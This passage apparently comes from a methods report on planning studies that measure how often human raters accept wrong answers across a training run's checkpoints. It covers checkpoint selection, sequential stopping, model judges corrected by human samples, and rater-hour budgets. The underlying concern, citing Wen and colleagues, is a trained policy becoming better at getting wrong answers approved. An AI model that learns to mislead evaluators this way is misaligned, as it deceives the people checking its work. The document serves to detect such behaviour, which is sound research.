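More ratings cannot replace more runs when evaluating a training recipe. If the final false positive rate has a standard deviation of 8 points between runs, the estimated difference between two recipes with three runs each has a standard error of 6.5 points, even if the ratings are perfectly precise.

### Fewer checkpoints, shared questions and early stopping

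Rating only five of the ten checkpoints halves the number of judgments. It also reduces the comparisons with the start to four, so the number of wrong answers needed per checkpoint, corrected for multiple comparisons, falls from 640 to about 546. But the evaluator can then locate a change only to within a longer stretch of training, unless the first results justify rating more checkpoints in that stretch.

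The starting model takes part in all nine comparisons, so its rate should be the most precise. If it gets three times as many ratings as each later checkpoint, the study needs a fifth fewer ratings than an even division would for the same precision in those nine comparisons. Comparisons between two later checkpoints become less precise than with the full, evenly divided set.

Using the same questions at two checkpoints removes some of the noise from differences between questions. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (Gao, Sicilia and Shi, 2026) measured this effect with human scores for machine translations. The variance of the difference between two systems' average scores was 16% to 181% higher, depending on the dataset, when the systems translated different texts than when they translated the same ones. Using the same texts would therefore have reduced the number of human scores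 needed by roughly 14% to 64%. Yes-or-no verdicts from different raters probably agree less closely than detailed quality scores, so the reduction in a checkpoint study is likely to be near the lower end of that range.

The saving also depends on finding questions that the policy gets wrong at both checkpoints. If correctness rises from 50% to 80%, at most a fifth of the questions qualify, so the evaluator needs at least 1,925 questions to obtain 385 pairs. The result applies only to questions that the policy has not learned to solve.

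Sequential testing requires fewer ratings when the change is large. The evaluator tests the difference partway through and stops if the result is already clear. Testing twice at the usual threshold would raise the risk of a false alarm from 5% to about 8%, so the first test has to be stricter. The O'Brien–Fleming rule, common in clinical trials, requires a difference of 2.80 standard errors at the halfway point and 1.98 at the end.

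With this rule, the maximum number of wrong answers per checkpoint rises only from 385 to 388. If the false positive rate has risen from 0.40 to 0.65, the study stops after 194 wrong answers per checkpoint about 99% of the time. If it has risen only to 0.50, the study stops there about 21% of the time. But studies that stop early tend to overestimate the change, because a chance overestimate is more likely to cross the threshold. The evaluator should correct for this before plotting the results with those of other checkpoints.

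Checkpoints can also be chosen sequentially. Raters first judge answers from the starting and final checkpoints, then judge the others only if those two differ. A run with no lasting change then requires 1,540 judgments instead of 7,700. This plan misses a rise that later reverses, and it can't be used to catch problems during training.

### Model judgments corrected by a human sample

A model judge can reduce the number of human ratings needed without replacing them. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) gives a general method for combining a small set of trusted measurements with many cheap predictions. To estimate a false positive rate, people rate n wrong answers, and a judge rates those and N others. The estimate is the judge's acceptance rate on the N others plus the correction described for model judges, which is the average of (human verdict − judge's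 verdict) on the n answers, counting acceptance as 1 and rejection as 0. The 95% interval extends 1.96 × √(D/n + J/N) on either side of the estimate, where D is the variance of the difference between the human and judge's verdicts and J is the variance of the judge's verdicts.

The method makes no assumption about how good the judge is, but its basic form assumes that the answers people rate come from the same distribution as the rest. The evaluator therefore needs people to rate a sample of answers from every checkpoint.

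A poor model judge can make the estimate less precise than human ratings alone. In the invented calibration from the discussion of model judges, the corrected estimate has a standard error of at least 4.5 points at step 0, compared with 4.7 for human ratings alone. By step 100, the judge disagrees with people on 35 of the 100 answers, and the corrected estimate's standard error is at least 5.6 points, compared with 4.9 for human ratings alone.

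*PPI++* (2023) addresses this weakness by multiplying the judge's verdicts by a weight estimated from the data. A weight of zero ignores the judge, and a weight of one gives the original method. When the judge has rated many more answers than people have, the best weight reduces the number of human ratings needed by a fraction equal to the squared correlation between the judge's verdicts and people's. In the invented calibration, this reduction falls from 30% at step 0 to 12% at step 100, because the judge's verdicts match people's less closely at the later checkpoint.

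*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives the variance of the unweighted estimate in terms of the judge's error rates, which helps in planning a study. The table assumes that people accept half of the wrong answers, that the judge errs equally often in both directions, and that the judge has rated a very large number of answers.

| Judge's agreement with people | Human ratings saved, original method | Human ratings saved, best weight |
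|---|---|---|
| 65% | None (40% more needed) | 9% |
| 75% | 0% | 25% |
| 85% | 40% | 49% |
| 95% | 80% | 81% |

People do not agree with one another well enough to expect the highest savings. Two programmers' verdicts had a correlation of 0.63, and if a model's verdicts correlated equally well with a programmer's, the saving would be about 40%. The 0.63 figure covers right and wrong programs together, and the correlation may be lower among wrong programs alone.

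A limited supply of answers reduces the saving further. If people rate 200 of 1,000 wrong answers and the judge rates all 1,000, the variance falls by a fraction equal to four fifths of the squared correlation between their ratings.

Gao, Sicilia and Shi tested the weighted method on six translation datasets, with 20 to 200 human-scored texts and 800 others. It consistently detected differences between systems more often than human scores alone did. When one language-model metric was used alone, the nominal 95% intervals contained the true difference only about 30% of the time. Correcting it with the human scores brought this close to 95%. In simulations with few human scores, however, the standard test could produce too many false alarms, and a permutation test was more reliable. They also warn that using the same scores to choose the weight and calculate the interval can make the result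 look too precise.

*Noisy but Valid* (2026) describes a related method for deciding whether a rate is below a fixed limit, such as whether the false positive rate is below 50%. The method estimates the judge's true and false positive rates from a small human-labeled sample and accounts for the uncertainty in those estimates when setting the test's threshold. In a study of human approval, the raters' verdicts would be the labels for that sample.

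The model's verdicts are a minor expense. *JudgeLM* (2023) reports spending about $4,000 on 100,000 GPT-4 judgments. At 4 cents each, 7,700 judgments cost about $308. Paying for a larger judge or for repeated verdicts may bring little benefit. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) compared Qwen3 judges with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters. Moving up one size brought a robust gain only from 1.7 to 4 billion, and repeated verdicts added little when their errors were correlated.

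### Three budgets

The budgets below apply to one training run with no savings. They assume independent judgments, equal numbers of right and wrong answers, and a starting false positive rate of 0.40. The detectable rise is the smallest that a comparison with the starting model has an 80% chance of detecting, while keeping the risk of a false alarm below 5% over the whole study.

| | Small | Medium | Large |
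|---|---|---|---|
| Checkpoints rated | 2 | 5 | 10 |
| Wrong answers per checkpoint | 100 | 300 | 640 |
| Total judgments | 400 | 3,000 | 12,800 |
| Hours for story questions | 20 | 150 | 640 |
| Pay for story questions | $600–$1,200 | $4,500–$9,000 | $19,200–$38,400 |
| Hours for programs | 67 | 500 | 2,133 |
| Smallest detectable rise | 19 points | 13.5 points | 10 points |

The small budget is enough to check whether a finished run has had an effect as large as the one Wen and colleagues found on the story questions. The medium budget needs about as many rater hours as their whole study and is also enough to show roughly when a large rise began. The large budget is enough to detect a 10-point rise at any of nine later checkpoints. Also rating a control run would double each budget.

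If differences between raters increase the required number of judgments by half, the smallest rises that the same budgets can reliably detect are about 24, 16.5 and 12 points. Detecting a 5-point rise would take about 306 hours of rating on the story questions for just two checkpoints, even if the judgments were independent.

A team can also detect a smaller rise by giving up information about when it began. If it spends the medium budget's 150 hours on only the first and last checkpoints, it can rate 750 wrong answers from each and detect a rise of about 7 points.
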